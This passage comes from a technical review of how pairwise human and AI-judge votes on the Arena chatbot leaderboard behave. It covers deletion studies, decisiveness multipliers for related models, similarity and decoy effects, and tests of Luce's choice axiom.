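The researchers describe the second case as "sparse or disconnected", but these are different problems. If the comparisons form an unbroken chain, the fit still has a definite answer, but a less precise one. In a chain of evenly matched models with 100 votes per link, the standard error of the gap between two scores is 35 points for neighbours and 70 for models four steps apart. The four misplaced models had true scores of 1,200, 1,150, 1,101 and 1,000, so chance could easily have reordered some of them. Each case has only one simulated set of votes, so it is hard to tell whether chance or a broken chain misplaced the models.

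The paper doesn't show that Arena's comparisons have ever split into separate groups. A split is unlikely with millions of votes, because each generation of models overlaps with the next and even weak models sometimes win. The more likely problem is that models from different years are connected through a long chain of comparisons, each based on the prompts of its time. If B's lead over A comes from votes cast in 2023 and C's lead over B from votes cast in 2025, combining them to get C's lead over A assumes that B did equally well on both sets of prompts.

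### From 100,000 votes to nine million

None of these teams removed a model from the full set of votes behind Arena's main text board. Fleisig and colleagues note that the board had more than 5 million votes when they wrote; it had over 9 million by late November 2026. They expect their results to apply directly only to Arena's smaller boards, such as those for coding and search, which have around 100,000 votes each.

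More votes do not automatically mean more votes per comparison, because the number of models has grown as well.

| | Arena-55k | Fleisig and colleagues' sample | Text board, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 64 | 55 | 427 |
| Votes per pair, on average | 29 | 67 | 102 |
| Votes per model, on average | 1,800 | 3,600 | 43,000 |
| Standard error of an average model's score | 8 points | 6 points | 2 points |

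The standard errors assume evenly matched opponents. Chance should reorder established models much less on the live board than in the samples. But a newly listed model may have only 1,000 votes, which would make its score less certain than the average model's in either sample.

Under Arena's present weights, removing one model from a pool of 427 should have about a seventh of the systematic effect on the other scores that it has in a pool of 64. But if the scores cover a similar range, the gaps between 427 models are also about a seventh as large. The two changes roughly cancel, so one removal could still move other models by about as many places as in the samples, though each place would represent a much smaller difference in score. A move of one to four places is small compared with the rank spreads that Arena publishes.

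The current weights should also reduce some of the effects that Fleisig and colleagues found. Their fit counted every vote equally, so the 14,000 votes involving Claude 3.5 Sonnet made up about 14% of the data. If every pair of models counted equally, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be one of each rival's 54 opponents and contribute less than 2% of that rival's average.

A large family's share of the pool, however, need not shrink as the pool grows. Five related models make up 9% of a pool of 55, as do 40 in a pool of 427. If removing those 40 shifted the other scores by as many points as removing the five, models would move more places on the live board than in the sample, because the live scores are closer together.

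## Observation of two-answer votes: are similar models judged differently?

In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu objected to Luce's axiom with an example in which a listener choosing between a Debussy quartet and Beethoven's eighth symphony is offered a second recording of the symphony. Textbooks retell the example with buses. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit models*, starts with a car and a blue bus that are equally fast, so half of commuters choose each. Then a red bus, otherwise identical to the blue one, starts running. Luce's axiom keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus at 1 to 1, so each of the three options must get a third of the commuters. But a new bus that differs only in colour gives drivers no reason to switch. As Blavatskyy (2023) describes the objection, the car should keep its half and the blue bus should lose half of its passengers to the red one. The odds of the car over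 the blue bus would then rise to 2 to 1.

Arena's voters see only two answers at a time, so a third model can't take votes from either of them. If similarity matters here, it must change how lopsided the votes are.

Suppose the second recording of the symphony is the same performance with slightly better sound. Almost everyone who compares the two recordings will prefer the second, because nothing else differs. The better sound hardly matters against the Debussy quartet, since most people choose by whether they want to hear a quartet or a symphony. Both recordings therefore do about equally well against the quartet. The product rule then predicts a nearly even split between the two recordings, even though the direct vote is nearly unanimous.

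AI models come in families of this kind, with dated versions, several sizes and successive generations. If users judge models in the same family more sharply than other pairs, the product rule fails in a predictable way. The order of two models could then depend on which other members of their families are in the pool.

### Shared noise makes a comparison sharper

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that an option's appeal varies around a fixed score from one judgement to the next. On Arena, the appeal of model *i*'s answer would be *s<sub>i</sub>* plus a noise term for whatever makes this answer more or less attractive to this voter than the model's answers usually are. The voter picks the answer with more appeal. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens if the noise terms of two models are correlated.

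Let the noise be normally distributed with standard deviation σ for every model, and let ρ be the correlation between the noise terms of models *i* and *j*. The difference between the two terms then has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), so

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_i-s_j}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Noise that the two models share cancels out. If both versions of a model misread a prompt in the same way, for example, the mistake favours neither. Less noise remains to hide the gap in quality, so the better model wins more often. If ρ<sub>0</sub> is the correlation for unrelated models, the gap between two relatives counts for more by the factor

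$$k=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho_0}{1-\rho}}$$

This is the decisiveness multiplier, *k*. If the noise is uncorrelated for unrelated models and has a correlation of 0.75 for two versions of the same model, *k* is 2. A score gap that gives the better of two unrelated models 60% of the votes would give the better of the two versions 69%. In the Bradley–Terry formula, *k* changes the log-odds from *s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>* to *k*(*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>*), so odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1 when *k* is 2.

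If every pair had the same multiplier, the multiplier would only stretch the scale, and the product rule would still hold. The rule fails when pairs of related models have a larger multiplier than other pairs. Exact copies still split their votes evenly because the gap between them is zero.

Amos Tversky's 1972 theory of elimination by aspects makes the same prediction without noise terms. A chooser picks a feature at random, with important features more likely to come up, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. A feature that both options have can't eliminate either, so only the features they don't share affect the choice. Suppose two versions of a model share features with a total weight of 95, and the new version has extra features with a weight of 4 and the old one extras with a weight of 1. Against an unrelated model with a weight of 100, the new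 version wins 49.7% of choices and the old one 49.0%. The product rule implies that the new version should beat the old one 51% of the time, but it wins 80%, because its extras have four times the weight.

The nested logit, which economists developed in the 1970s to predict travel choices, puts similar options into groups called nests. Each nest has a number λ between 0 and 1, which is lower when its options are more alike. For two options in the same nest, the model uses the Bradley–Terry formula with the score gap divided by λ, so the multiplier is 1/λ. Nests can contain smaller nests. For example, a lab's nest can contain a nest for each generation of its models, which holds the versions in that generation. More closely related models must then have multipliers at least as large as those of more distantly related ones.

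According to *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2024), in all of these theories a choice between two options depends on the difference in their value divided by a measure of how different they are. The theories share one testable implication, called moderate transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, A's share of the votes against C must be at least as large as the smaller of those two winning shares. The Bradley–Terry model requires it to be at least as large as the larger one. The earlier example, in which A beat B 55 to 45, B beat C 70 to 30 and A only tied C, fails even the weaker condition. Similarity alone therefore could not have produced it, although differences between voters could.

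### How one model's relative can reorder others

Similarity never changes which of two models wins their direct votes, but it can change their fitted order. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example with three options, A, B and C, ranked from best to worst. A beats B and C by the same narrow margin, while voters tell B and C apart much more reliably. In one version, A wins 60% of votes against each of the others and B wins 88% against C.

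With these win rates, as with the similar ones in the earlier example, the fitted ranking contradicts the majorities. With equal votes per pair, B finishes about 21 Elo points ahead of A, but without C, A leads B by 69 points. Xing attributes the differences in sharpness to voters' attention, but the arithmetic is the same if B and C are near-copies.

A company could therefore raise its model's score by entering a slightly worse near-copy, because the model would beat the copy more often than the difference in quality warrants. A slightly better near-copy would lower the original's score. In Xing's example, though, a given difference in quality counts ten times as much between B and C as between A and C. Whether this matters on Arena depends on how large the multipliers are.

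### Relatives on Arena

Bakshi and colleagues estimated them from a public log of 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at any votes, they sorted the model pairs into four groups by lineage. Version pairs are releases of one model at different dates or in different modes, such as the March and June 2023 editions of GPT-4. Size pairs are different sizes or tiers of one generation, such as Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Same-lab pairs come from different generations of one lab's models, and all other pairs count as unrelated.

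The researchers dropped ties, then dropped pairs with fewer than 50 remaining votes, leaving 2,650 pairs and 1.14 million votes. They then jointly fitted one score per model and one multiplier for each kind of related pair, with the multiplier for unrelated pairs set to 1.

| Relation | Pairs | Multiplier | 95% interval | Implied noise correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 0.47 |
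| Sizes | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 0.37 |
| Same lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 0.20 |

The multiplier is larger for more closely related models, as the nested logit requires. The last column assumes that unrelated models have uncorrelated noise. If the correlation between their noise is 0.3 instead, the three figures become 0.63, 0.56 and 0.44.

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. No single model family accounts for the result. The 17 version pairs come from only 12 families, but the version multiplier stayed between 1.34 and 1.43 whichever family was left out.

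The two Llama 3 models, a pair with many votes, show the effect. The 70-billion-parameter model won 64.7% of 7,797 decided votes against the 8-billion one, a lead of 105 Elo points. Their results against the same other models imply a win rate of 60.3%, or a lead of 73 points. The standard error of the direct result is about half a percentage point, so chance in those votes can't explain the difference.

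Bakshi and colleagues extended this comparison to every pair with at least three shared opponents. They used the product rule to predict each pair's odds from its results against each shared opponent, averaged the predictions, and compared the average with the pair's direct votes, which weren't used in the predictions. If the product rule holds, the direct log-odds should rise one for one with the predicted log-odds, giving a slope of 1. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated pairs, 1.28 for version pairs, 1.23 for size pairs and 1.10 for same-lab pairs. These slopes are stronger evidence than the fitted multipliers because they don't depend on one set of scores for the whole pool.

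Unrelated pairs follow the product rule on average, with a slope of 0.99. The variance of win rates in the log was 1.7 times what chance alone would produce, so individual pairs can still depart from the rule in either direction.

Arena often compares a new model with its predecessor just after launch, and the prompts and voters change over time. To check whether this timing could explain the multipliers, Bakshi and colleagues gave each model a separate score for every week, and the multipliers hardly changed. Pairs of unrelated models that joined Arena within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so being new at the same time does not make votes more decisive.

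### Ties weaken the effect for versions

Users also vote for a tie more often when the two models are related. They did so in 44% of votes on version pairs and 43% on size pairs, compared with 35% on unrelated pairs. This fits the idea that near-copies differ in only a few details. Users see no difference when those details don't show up in the two answers, but when they do, no other differences distract from them.

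How an analyst treats ties therefore affects the result. Bakshi and colleagues tried several treatments, including Roger Davidson's 1970 model, which counts a tie as a separate outcome.

| Treatment of the votes | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Davidson's model, all ties | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Davidson's model, without "both are bad" votes | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
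| Each tie as half a win for both models | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Ties dropped, separate scores each week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties dropped, each model's first four weeks left out | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |

All the multipliers are above 1, but the version multiplier ranges from 1.19 to 1.64. Counting each tie as half a win gives the lowest figures because it pulls win rates towards 50%, and related models tie more often. Bakshi and colleagues say Arena counts ties this way. If so, the distortion in Arena's own scores is smaller than the multiplier of 1.37 suggests.

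### Newer models and the wording of answers

The researchers repeated the analysis on 135,634 votes from April to July 2025, which covered 53 newer models. With the same minimum of 50 decided votes per pair, the multipliers were 1.23 for versions, 1.21 for sizes and 1.16 for same-lab pairs. The interval for versions ran from 0.97 to 2.37, which includes 1, so that figure is weak evidence on its own. With a minimum of 30 votes, the three multipliers together differed from 1 by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.004, or 0.008 after allowing for the extra variation in the votes). The newer data are consistent with the older result but add little precision.

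They also contain the text of both answers, so Bakshi and colleagues could measure similarity directly. Their main measure compares the words in two answers and gives rare words more weight. Averaged over many prompts, version pairs were 2.4 to 3.0 standard deviations more alike in wording than the average pair.

In the 2025 votes, each additional standard deviation of similarity in wording raised the multiplier by 12%. Once the fit included wording, knowing the models' lineage added almost nothing. In a set of about 106,000 votes from summer 2024, wording had a weaker effect, similarity in formatting was a better predictor, and lineage still added information. Smaller samples of the 2025 votes gave the same result as the full set, so sample size does not explain the difference between the two years.

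In both sets, similar wording predicts decisive votes better than similar meaning does. That fits the theory, since two answers with the same layout and phrasing leave a reader fewer differences to weigh. It doesn't show that wording is the cause, because models with a common origin write alike but also tend to know the same facts and make the same mistakes.

Evidence from outside Arena is mixed. Bakshi and colleagues found multipliers above 1 in MultiPref, a dataset designed to compare every pair of six models equally often, but MultiPref has only one size pair and the interval is wide. When people judged short summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, their votes were less decisive if the two summaries had similar meanings, the opposite of the pattern on Arena.

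### The order barely changes

Correcting for lineage hardly affects the leaderboard. Bakshi and colleagues ranked the 129 models twice, once with a plain Bradley–Terry fit and once with a fit that includes the multipliers and a separate tendency to tie for each kind of relative. The two orders had a rank correlation of 0.9999. Scores moved by 2.2 Elo points on average and by 8 at most. When the researchers ranked models by Arena's method, none moved more than three places, and no two relatives swapped order.

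Votes between unrelated models largely determine the scores because they make up about 89% of the total. By a rough calculation, adding one relative has little effect in a large pool. Suppose B has an older version that is 87 points weaker, a typical gap between relatives, and users vote as if that gap were 1.37 times as large. In a pool of three models with equal votes per pair, adding the older version could put B ahead of a rival that is up to 10 points better. In a pool of 427 roughly equal models, it would raise B relative to the rival by less than a tenth of a point.

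A large family has only slightly more effect. If B had 39 relatives in that pool, all 87 points weaker and judged with the same-lab multiplier of 1.12, the exaggerated wins over them would raise B by about 1 point. Even with a multiplier of 1.37 for all of them, the gain would be under 3 points. Such shifts could reorder models that are nearly tied. They would be smaller for a model in the middle of its family, because its exaggerated losses to stronger relatives would offset its exaggerated wins over weaker ones.

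These results concern only similarity, and pool independence can fail in other ways. Bakshi and colleagues compared two fits to the same pool without removing any model. If unrelated models appeal to different groups of users, a third model can still reorder them, and correcting for lineage does not prevent this. The order may also be less stable on smaller boards. In the 2025 votes, correcting for answer similarity moved some of the 53 models by as much as 21 points, mostly those whose answers were unlike the other models' answers.

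### The odds between relatives

A lab deciding whether to replace a model needs to know how often users prefer the new version to the old one. If it estimates this from Arena's scores, the estimate will usually be too close to 50%. On votes that Bakshi and colleagues held back from the 2024 log, the log-odds between related models were about 9% larger than the plain scores predicted, so a predicted lead of 100 points corresponds to an actual lead of about 109. This average is well below the 37% for versions of the same model, partly because most related pairs share only a lab.

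More votes against other models do not remove the error in a new version's estimated win rate against the old version. Bakshi and colleagues simulated a lab that collects votes on the new version in two ways, and measured the typical error for each. The simulation assumes that the multipliers from the 2024 log are correct.

| Votes collected | Votes against unrelated models | Direct votes against the old version |
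|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 300 | 3.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 3,000 | 2.7 points | 0.9 points |

Votes against unrelated models never bring the error much below 2.5 percentage points, because the product rule gives the wrong answer even when every score is exact. About 260 direct votes bring the error down to 3 points. The buyer who preferred direct votes to indirect evidence therefore has a stronger case when the two models are related.

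### Voters who differ could produce the same pattern

Differences in users' tastes are another possible explanation, besides correlated noise. Suppose every user picks a model's new version over its old one 60% of the time (odds of 3 to 2). Half of users like the versions' shared style and pick the old version over an unrelated model, C, with odds of 3 to 1. The other half dislike the style and pick C over the old version with the same odds. Each user's votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

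Across all users, the old version ties with C. The new version beats C in 82% of votes from the first half of users and 33% from the second half, or 57.6% overall. The product rule therefore predicts that the new version will win 57.6% of votes against the old one, but it wins 60%. The multiplier is 1.33, close to the 1.37 on Arena, although no user finds related models easier to compare than unrelated ones.

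Prompts can have the same effect if two related models are both good at coding and poor at poetry. Bakshi and colleagues sorted the 2025 prompts into 20 topics and scored each model separately on each topic. The multipliers rose slightly instead of shrinking, so differences between these broad topics do not explain them. Differences within a topic or between users still might.

Bakshi and colleagues found more direct evidence of shared noise in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated several answers to the same prompt. After adjusting for each model's average rating, they found a correlation of 0.50 between ratings of two versions of the same model, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. But the 0.50 is based on only two pairs of versions, and raters' lasting preference for one lab's style would also make the ratings rise and fall together.

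*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) develops a test for this kind of ambiguity. The test checks whether pooled choices could be an average over people who each follow a simple rule that depends only on the values of the two options. If no such average fits, some pairs must be harder to compare than others for at least some individuals. The invented example above would pass as such an average, so a multiplier of 1.33 does not by itself show that similarity affects individual votes.

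The distinction matters less for the leaderboard than for psychology, because under either explanation the scores understate how often users prefer the better of two related models. But it does affect the remedy, since separate rankings for different groups of users would reduce the error only if differences between those groups caused it.

### Limited attention

Xing gives another reason why some votes are more decisive than others. Users with little time may miss an important difference, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. When they do, the votes split almost evenly, and the Bradley–Terry fit rates the two answers as nearly equal in quality. In Xing's formula, the log-odds equal the true difference in quality multiplied by the attention users give the pair, plus a term for habits such as preferring a familiar format.

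The attention multiplier plays the same mathematical role as the decisiveness multiplier. However, Bakshi and colleagues argue that limited attention should make votes between near-copies less decisive, because their differences are hard to spot, whereas on Arena those votes are more decisive. This counts against the simplest form of the attention account but does not rule it out. Two similar answers may be easier to compare because the reader can skip what they share, in which case the attention account would also predict more decisive votes between similar models.

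Xing tested whether any set of scores could explain the votes in Arena-55k, the dataset used in two of the deletion studies. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decided votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The test splits the log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a remainder that breaks the product rule. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total variation. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than once in a hundred trials.

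The product rule therefore fails on these votes, but not by much. The result was weaker when each tie counted as half a win for both models (*p* = 0.06). Xing acknowledges that pooling votes from different users and prompts could produce the same departures from the rule as limited attention.

### What pairwise votes cannot reveal

These explanations are hard to tell apart partly because different quality scores can fit the same votes. Xing proves that if each pair can have its own attention multiplier, any quality scores that agree with the majority in every pair fit the win rates perfectly. For example, a 55 to 45 result could mean a small quality difference that users see clearly or a large one that they mostly overlook. If each pair can also have its own habit term, even scores that contradict every majority fit.

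*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar limit for Thurstone's model. With three or more options, infinitely many combinations of scores and noise correlations give the same win rates for every pair. In the simplest case, all the options are equally good, and votes on every pair split evenly whether the noise terms are strongly correlated or uncorrelated, so the votes contain no information about similarity.

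In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) nevertheless estimated correlations among 129 Arena models. They restricted the correlations to a few underlying factors, but this still added 516 parameters to the 129 scores. On the votes used for fitting, the correlations roughly halved the typical error in predicted wins per pair, from 35 to 17. On votes set aside for testing, the error was about 30 with or without them, so most of the improvement came from fitting chance variation.

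Ameli and colleagues also found that including correlations affected the ranking more than any other modeling choice, although all their rankings were similar and the top models kept stable places. This is compatible with the tiny changes that Bakshi and colleagues found, because a flexible statistical model can move scores to match chance patterns, especially among low-ranked models, whereas three multipliers based on lineage leave little room for that.

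Bakshi and colleagues avoid the general limit by fixing the groups of pairs in advance and estimating only one number for each group, using unrelated pairs as the standard. They don't try to learn from the votes which pairs are special. This approach can show that related models as a group are judged more decisively, but it can't measure the noise correlation of a particular pair or explain where the correlation comes from.

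Response times and choices among three options could provide information that two-answer votes lack. In an experiment that Xing re-analysed, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so the time a user takes to vote may help distinguish a near-tie from a difference that is hard to see. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that choices of the best of three options, unlike choices between two, are enough to recover both the scores and the correlations in Thurstone's model, up to an arbitrary zero point and scale.

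## Controlled experiments: menus of three or more answers

Under Luce's axiom, the odds of choosing A over B are the same on every menu that contains both. To test this directly, an experimenter shows people A and B, then A, B and C, and checks whether the odds change. Arena's two-answer votes can test only the product rule, which follows from the axiom. Even if the product rule held across all two-answer votes, the axiom could still fail when a third answer is added. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* extends the product rule to data that mix menus of different sizes.

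If independence of irrelevant alternatives failed on three-answer menus, that alone would not change Arena's ranking, because a voter who sees only A and B can't be influenced by C. Menu experiments help explain why votes between related models are more decisive. If shared noise is the reason, adding a near-copy of a model to a larger menu should take votes mostly from that model. The experiments also suggest what would happen on a site that showed three or more answers at once.

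### Tea, coffee and wagers

Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1963), in *Probabilities of Choices Among Very Similar Objects*, based an experiment on Debreu's objection. They imagined a person who usually takes tea when offered one cup of tea and one of coffee. Suppose the person takes tea 60% of the time, and a second cup of the same coffee is then added. Under Luce's axiom, the strengths are 3, 2 and 2, so the person now takes tea only 43% of the time and coffee 57%. Becker and colleagues found it hard to believe that an extra cup of coffee would make someone who usually takes tea switch to usually taking coffee.

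*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) tested the idea with wagers instead of drinks. People's choices did not keep the proportions that Luce's axiom requires, but they did satisfy a weaker condition called regularity, under which a new option can never raise the chance that someone chooses an existing one.

The marketing scholars Kohli and Jedidi list this experiment among several from the 1960s in which a new option changed the order of the old ones. Suppose A gets 60% of choices and B gets 40%. If a copy of A is added, B keeps its 40%, and A and its copy split the other 60% evenly, B has the largest share. A site that ranked models by their share of first choices could therefore put B above A simply because A was copied.

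Their list also includes a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky and Edward Russo on choices between two options. Bakshi and colleagues cite it as early evidence that people tell similar options apart more sharply than dissimilar ones, so it is a precedent for their Arena result more than for their menu test.

### A worse copy can help its twin

In the experiments so far, a near-copy competes with the option it resembles. Huber and colleagues found that a clearly inferior near-copy can help that option instead. They asked 153 business students to choose cars, beers, restaurants, lotteries, rolls of photographic film and television sets, each described by two numbers. One beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, while another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The researchers then added a decoy that was clearly worse than one of the two options but better than the other on one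 number, such as a $1.80 beer with a rating of 40.

Only about 2% of choices went to a decoy. Yet one car's share rose from 44% to 66% when the researchers added a car inferior to it, and the average gain across all products and decoys was 9 percentage points. This attraction effect violates both regularity and Luce's axiom. The gain was only 3 points among students who repeated the task two weeks later without the decoys. Huber and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to students repeating their earlier choices.

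They suggest several causes. One is that a beer rated 40 stretches the range of quality on the menu, which may make the gap between 50 and 70 look smaller. Decoys that stretched the range produced gains of 13 points, but stretching it further did not add to the gain, so range can't be the whole explanation. Another possible cause is that shoppers compare every pair of products and choose the one with the most wins, so the decoy helps the product that is sure to beat it. A model's average win rate on a leaderboard rises in the same way when the pool gains an opponent that it beats easily.

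A near-copy that is about as good as the original takes votes from it (the similarity effect), but one that is plainly worse gets few votes and may help the original (the attraction effect). Huber and colleagues think both effects can operate at once and partly cancel out. AI families contain both kinds of pairs. Two versions released a few months apart may be of similar quality, while a small model is usually plainly worse than one nine times its size. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether adding a related model hurts or helps the original.

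According to *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood, 2013), psychologists have found substantial evidence of both effects in consumer-style choices. But *Illustrated Guide to Context Effects* notes that the effects depend on how the options are laid out and how long people have to choose, and that the evidence is clearest when options have concrete, easily compared attributes such as prices. AI answers to a request for a poem have no such attributes, so the beer experiment is a weak guide to how people would choose among them.

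### Three-answer menus with AI judges

Bakshi and colleagues ran a menu test on AI answers, with AI models as judges. Eight inexpensive models answered 200 English prompts drawn at random from Arena. The models included two pairs that differed in version (Llama 3.1 and 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2) and two pairs that differed in size (Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 14 and 32 billion). Four judges from different labs made 138,400 judgements, each time picking the best of two or three anonymous answers.

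Call two related models A and A′, an outsider B, and an unrelated model U. The test compares the odds of B over A on a menu that includes A′ with the same odds on a menu that has U in its place:

$$\text{log-odds shift}=\ln\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}\ \text{on}\ \{A,A',B\}\;-\;\ln\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}\ \text{on}\ \{A,U,B\}$$

Under Luce's axiom the shift is zero. It is positive if A′ takes votes mostly from A. If all the models are equally good and A′ takes votes only from its twin, as the red bus does, the odds double and the shift is ln 2, or about 0.69.

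The choice of U matters because judges sometimes pick an answer for its position alone. Showing the answers in every position doesn't remove this problem. Suppose a judge prefers B to A by 2 to 1 but picks at random 10% of the time. If the third answer is weak and would get 10% of the considered choices, the recorded odds of B over A are 1.89. If it is strong and would get 70%, they are 1.73, because random picks then make up a larger share of the votes for A and B. Changing the third answer therefore shifts the log-odds by 0.09, even though the judge's considered choices satisfy the axiom.

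Bakshi and colleagues therefore used a strength-matched placebo. U was the model closest in strength to A′ among those from labs that had made neither A nor B. They chose it using scores from the first two judges, before the other two judges had run.

The table gives each judge's shift relative to this placebo, averaged over 16 combinations of related pair and outsider, with 95% intervals. The last column compares menus separately for each prompt.

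| Judge | Choices pooled over prompts | Within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | +0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) | +0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.13 (0.06 to 0.21) | +0.12 (0.02 to 0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.08 (−0.03 to 0.16) | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.08) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.07 (−0.04 to 0.18) | −0.10 (−0.25 to 0.06) |
| Average | +0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) | +0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) |

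The pooled average is clearly above zero, and the two judges that were not used to choose the placebo also average +0.10. But the effect is small, about a seventh of the full red-bus effect. With three equally good answers, the outsider would be chosen about 36% of the time instead of 33%.

On a three-answer site, a shift of 0.10 would move the gap between A and B by 17 Elo points on menus that also held A′. If the site drew answers at random from 427 models, A′ would appear on one in 425 of the menus with A and B, so its average effect on the gap would be a few hundredths of a point. A family of 40 such models would have an average effect of about 1.6 points.

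### An exception, and a prediction that failed

Bakshi and colleagues also fitted a nested logit to the choices, allowing for position habits and random picks. On three-answer menus, its similarity parameter λ was between 0.81 and 0.94 in seven of eight cases (four judges, with versions and sizes fitted separately). Values below 1 mean that related models take votes from each other.

The exception was Claude Haiku 5.5 on pairs of sizes, where λ was 1.21 (95% interval 1.03 to 1.40). For this judge, the larger model took votes from the outsider instead of from its smaller relative. This is consistent with the attraction effect, in which the smaller model may have acted as a decoy, but the experiment did not test this explanation. The result could also be due to chance, because at least one of eight independent 95% intervals would miss the true value about a third of the time.

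A nested logit uses the same λ for two-answer and three-answer menus, so a judge that separates relatives more sharply in pairs should also show a larger menu effect. The judges did not follow this pattern. DeepSeek V3.2 was no more decisive than usual between two sizes of a model, yet its λ for sizes on three-answer menus was the lowest of any judge. For three of the four judges, the λ values fitted to pairs predicted three-answer choices worse than Luce's axiom did. Arena's multipliers are therefore a poor basis for predicting how its users would choose among three answers.

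### How pooling creates a violation

The pooled shift can be positive even if choices on every prompt obey Luce's axiom. Suppose two related models, A and A′, are equally good on every prompt. On half of the prompts, each beats an unrelated model, B, with odds of 4 to 1, and on the other half B beats each with the same odds.

| Menu | Prompts that suit A and A′ | Other prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
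| A and B | A 80%, B 20% | A 20%, B 80% | A 50%, B 50% |
| A, A′ and B | A 44%, B 11% | A 17%, B 67% | A 31%, B 39% |

Adding A′ leaves the odds of A over B at 4 to 1 on the prompts that suit A and at 1 to 4 on the others. But over all prompts, the odds of B over A rise from 1 to 1.27, a shift of +0.24 in log-odds. A loses more votes to A′ than B does, because A′ is strong on the prompts where A got most of its votes and weak on those where B gets most of its votes.

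The judges' two-answer choices fit this explanation. When one version of a model did well on a prompt, the other tended to do well too, with a correlation of 0.35 between their win shares, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models. The average shift also fell from 0.10 to 0.03 when Bakshi and colleagues compared menus within prompts. Pooling probably accounts for part of the effect but may not account for all of it, because two judges still showed a clear shift within prompts.

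Only the within-prompt shift is evidence that a third answer changes how a judge compares the other two, which is what a psychologist would want to know. The pooled shift matters more for leaderboards because they also pool votes across prompts.

### People who rated several answers at once

AI judges may not choose as people do. The PRISM dataset offers some human evidence, because its 1,396 participants saw up to four answers on one screen and rated each from 1 to 100. Bakshi and colleagues treated the top-rated answer as the person's choice. They compared the odds of people choosing an unrelated model over a given model when the menu included one of the given model's relatives and when it did not.

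The shift was +0.17 (interval −0.06 to 0.39) for versions of the same model, −0.03 for different sizes, and +0.04 for other models from the same lab. None of these differed clearly from zero. The only clear shift was for Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1, at +0.40 (0.08 to 0.69). That is more than half of the full red-bus effect, but it comes from one pair of models from 2023, and the interval is wide.

PRISM's participants rated each answer separately, so a shift can occur even if the presence of one answer didn't change anyone's opinion of another. If two versions tend to please the same people on the same prompts, they will often compete for the top rating. Bakshi and colleagues calculated that the correlations between ratings alone would produce a shift of about +0.20 for versions, compared with an observed shift of +0.22 when they excluded menus with a tie for first place.

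### Rankings by language models in 2024

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, tested whether a language model keeps its order of the remaining options when one is removed. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, 1,140 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Each model ranked all four answers, then ranked the remaining three after the researchers removed one. A similarity score of 100 meant the order of those three had not changed.

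The scores ranged from about 65 for Llama 3 to about 80 for GPT-4o when the researchers removed a wrong answer, but fell to between 50 and 66 when they removed the correct one. Lower scores are to be expected in the second case, because the model had to order three wrong answers, and that order may be close to arbitrary.

Part of the instability probably came from position. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the models changed their preference in 17% to 33% of pairs. Removing an answer from a list also changes the position of the answers below it. These results come from 2024 models on questions with a correct answer, so they are weak evidence about current AI judges comparing open-ended answers, but they show why Bakshi and colleagues needed to rotate positions and use a placebo.

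### Why a general test needs so many choices

Luce estimated in 1959 that even the simplest test of the axiom, comparing the odds on a two-option menu with those on a three-option menu, would take thousands of choices. In the AI-judge experiment, if the three answers are about equally popular, detecting a shift of 0.10 takes roughly 4,800 independent judgements on each of the two menus, which reduces the standard error only to half the size of the shift.

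Econometricians later designed tests that remove an option, refit the scores and check whether they change, much like the deletion studies on Arena votes. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, recount that in simulations these tests often rejected the axiom when the choices obeyed it, even with very large samples, and often missed violations.

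Seshadri and Ugander found that how well any test for violations of independence can perform depends on the number of possible outcomes, where an outcome is a menum together with the option chosen from it. Ten models can form 1,013 menus of two or more, with 5,110 outcomes, and twenty models have about 10.5 million outcomes. A violation could affect just a few menus, so a test that must catch every possible violation has to cover them all.

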